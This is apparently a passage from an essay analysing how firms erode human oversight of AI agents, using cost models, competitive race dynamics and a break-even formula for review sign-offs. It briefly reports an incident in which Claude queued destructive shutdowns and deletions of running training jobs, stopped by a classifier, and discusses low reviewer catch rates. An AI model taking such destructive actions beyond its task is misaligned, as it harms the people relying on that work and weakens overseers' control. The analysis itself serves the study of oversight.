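An organisation can also remove its checks gradually, with a good reason each time. In *The Shifting Bottleneck*, Bhatia advises managers to automate the slowest human step, see where work piles up next, and plan to eliminate that step too. Bhatia reports that when Unilever used AI to filter out 80% of job applicants, the pressure moved to the managers who interview the rest. Bhatia thinks people should always set the goals and judge the results, but also writes that they shouldn't delegate the judging "just yet". This is one commentator's opinion, but a manager who follows the advice will always have another check to remove.

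Suppose a firm has ten checks, each of which independently catches 30% of the bad actions that reach it. Each check costs $50,000 a year in time and delay. The firm's agents attempt 100 bad actions a year, and each one that gets through costs $10,000. With all ten checks, about three get through. Removing one check lets through about 1.2 more a year, so the firm saves $50,000 and loses about $12,000. If only one check remained, removing it would let through 30 more, at a cost of $300,000.

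A well-informed firm that bore the whole loss would stop after removing four checks. A firm that bore only part of it would go further:

| Share of the loss the firm bears | Checks it keeps | Bad actions that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 12 |
| Half | 4 | 24 |
| A tenth | 0 | 100 |

Gradual removal is therefore sometimes justified, because some checks cost more than they are worth. It goes too far when someone else bears the losses, or when the firm can't see them. After the firm removes its first check, the expected number of bad actions that get through rises from 2.8 to 4.0 a year, but there is still more than a 40% chance of three or fewer, so the managers could easily conclude that the check did nothing. If they judge every later removal against the previous year instead of the original ten checks, they may never notice how much protection they have lost.

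Competition makes oversight harder to restore once firms have dropped it. Armstrong and colleagues describe a process in which each team reduces its safety a little in response to the others, until no team gains by going further. The first firm to drop a check gets ahead until its rivals drop theirs too. After that, any firm that restores the check alone will fall behind.

### When checks save time

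So far, full delegation has always been at least slightly faster. Faulty automation can make it slower, because someone has to repair the mistakes. A sign-off saves time overall if

sign-off time < chance of error × catch rate × time lost to an error

Suppose an AI takes ten hours to do a task and a person takes half an hour to review and sign off on it. One task in fifty contains an error that would take 40 hours to repair later, and reviewers catch 70% of these errors in time to avoid the repair. The sign-off then saves an average of 34 minutes of repair per task, slightly more than the 30 minutes it takes. A firm that dropped the sign-off would fall behind, so its rivals would have no reason to copy it.

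This protection is easily lost. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the sign-off saves less than seven minutes. If better AI reduces the error rate from one task in 50 to one in 500, even the good reviewers save only about three minutes. The sign-off may still be worthwhile if the remaining errors harm people outside the firm, but the firm can no longer justify it as a way to work faster.

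A full delegator can also avoid many damaging mistakes without involving people. Inside Anthropic, Claude once tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of AI chips. Auto mode's classifier flagged the commands before they ran, without needing a person to review every command. An organisation with no checks could have lost far more time than it saved by skipping them.

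Rare accidents may also come too late to discourage imitation. Suppose ten firms drop oversight, and each runs a 2% risk each year of a ruinous accident. The chance that all ten survive the first year is 82%. In that case, a rival that kept oversight would see ten faster competitors with no apparent problems, and it might drop its own checks before the accidents that would have justified keeping them.
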